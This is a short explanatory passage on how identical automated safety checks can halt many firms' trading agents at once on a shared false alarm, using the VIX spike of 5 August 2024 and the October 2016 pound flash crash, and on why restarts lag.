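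A separate danger is that many firms halt at once because of the same false alarm. Suppose each of 20 firms is wrongly halted 1% of the time. If they all read the same feed and apply the same test, all 20 will be halted together 1% of the time, averaging about four minutes per trading day. If their false alarms are independent, ten or more firms will practically never be halted together.

On 5 August 2024, any VIX reading above about 25.4 would have set off a checker that took its baseline from the narrow range before the previous day's open and used the common alarm limit on the robust score. The index was far above that level within 15 seconds of its first message, so all such checkers would have halted their agents at 3:15 in the morning, without any exchange deciding to stop trading.

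Restarting trading is less orderly than stopping it. When the pound fell in October 2016, the firms' own halts lasted between two and 30 minutes, and many firms required a manager to approve the restart. The pound had recovered most of its fall after one minute, so even a two-minute halt kept a firm from buying when buyers were scarcest.

No single firm can see this pattern in its own records, which contain only its own halt and a good reason for it. A regulator or a broker with many automated customers could see it. UK supervisory data later showed that some firms' share of trading in the pound had risen sharply while others withdrew.
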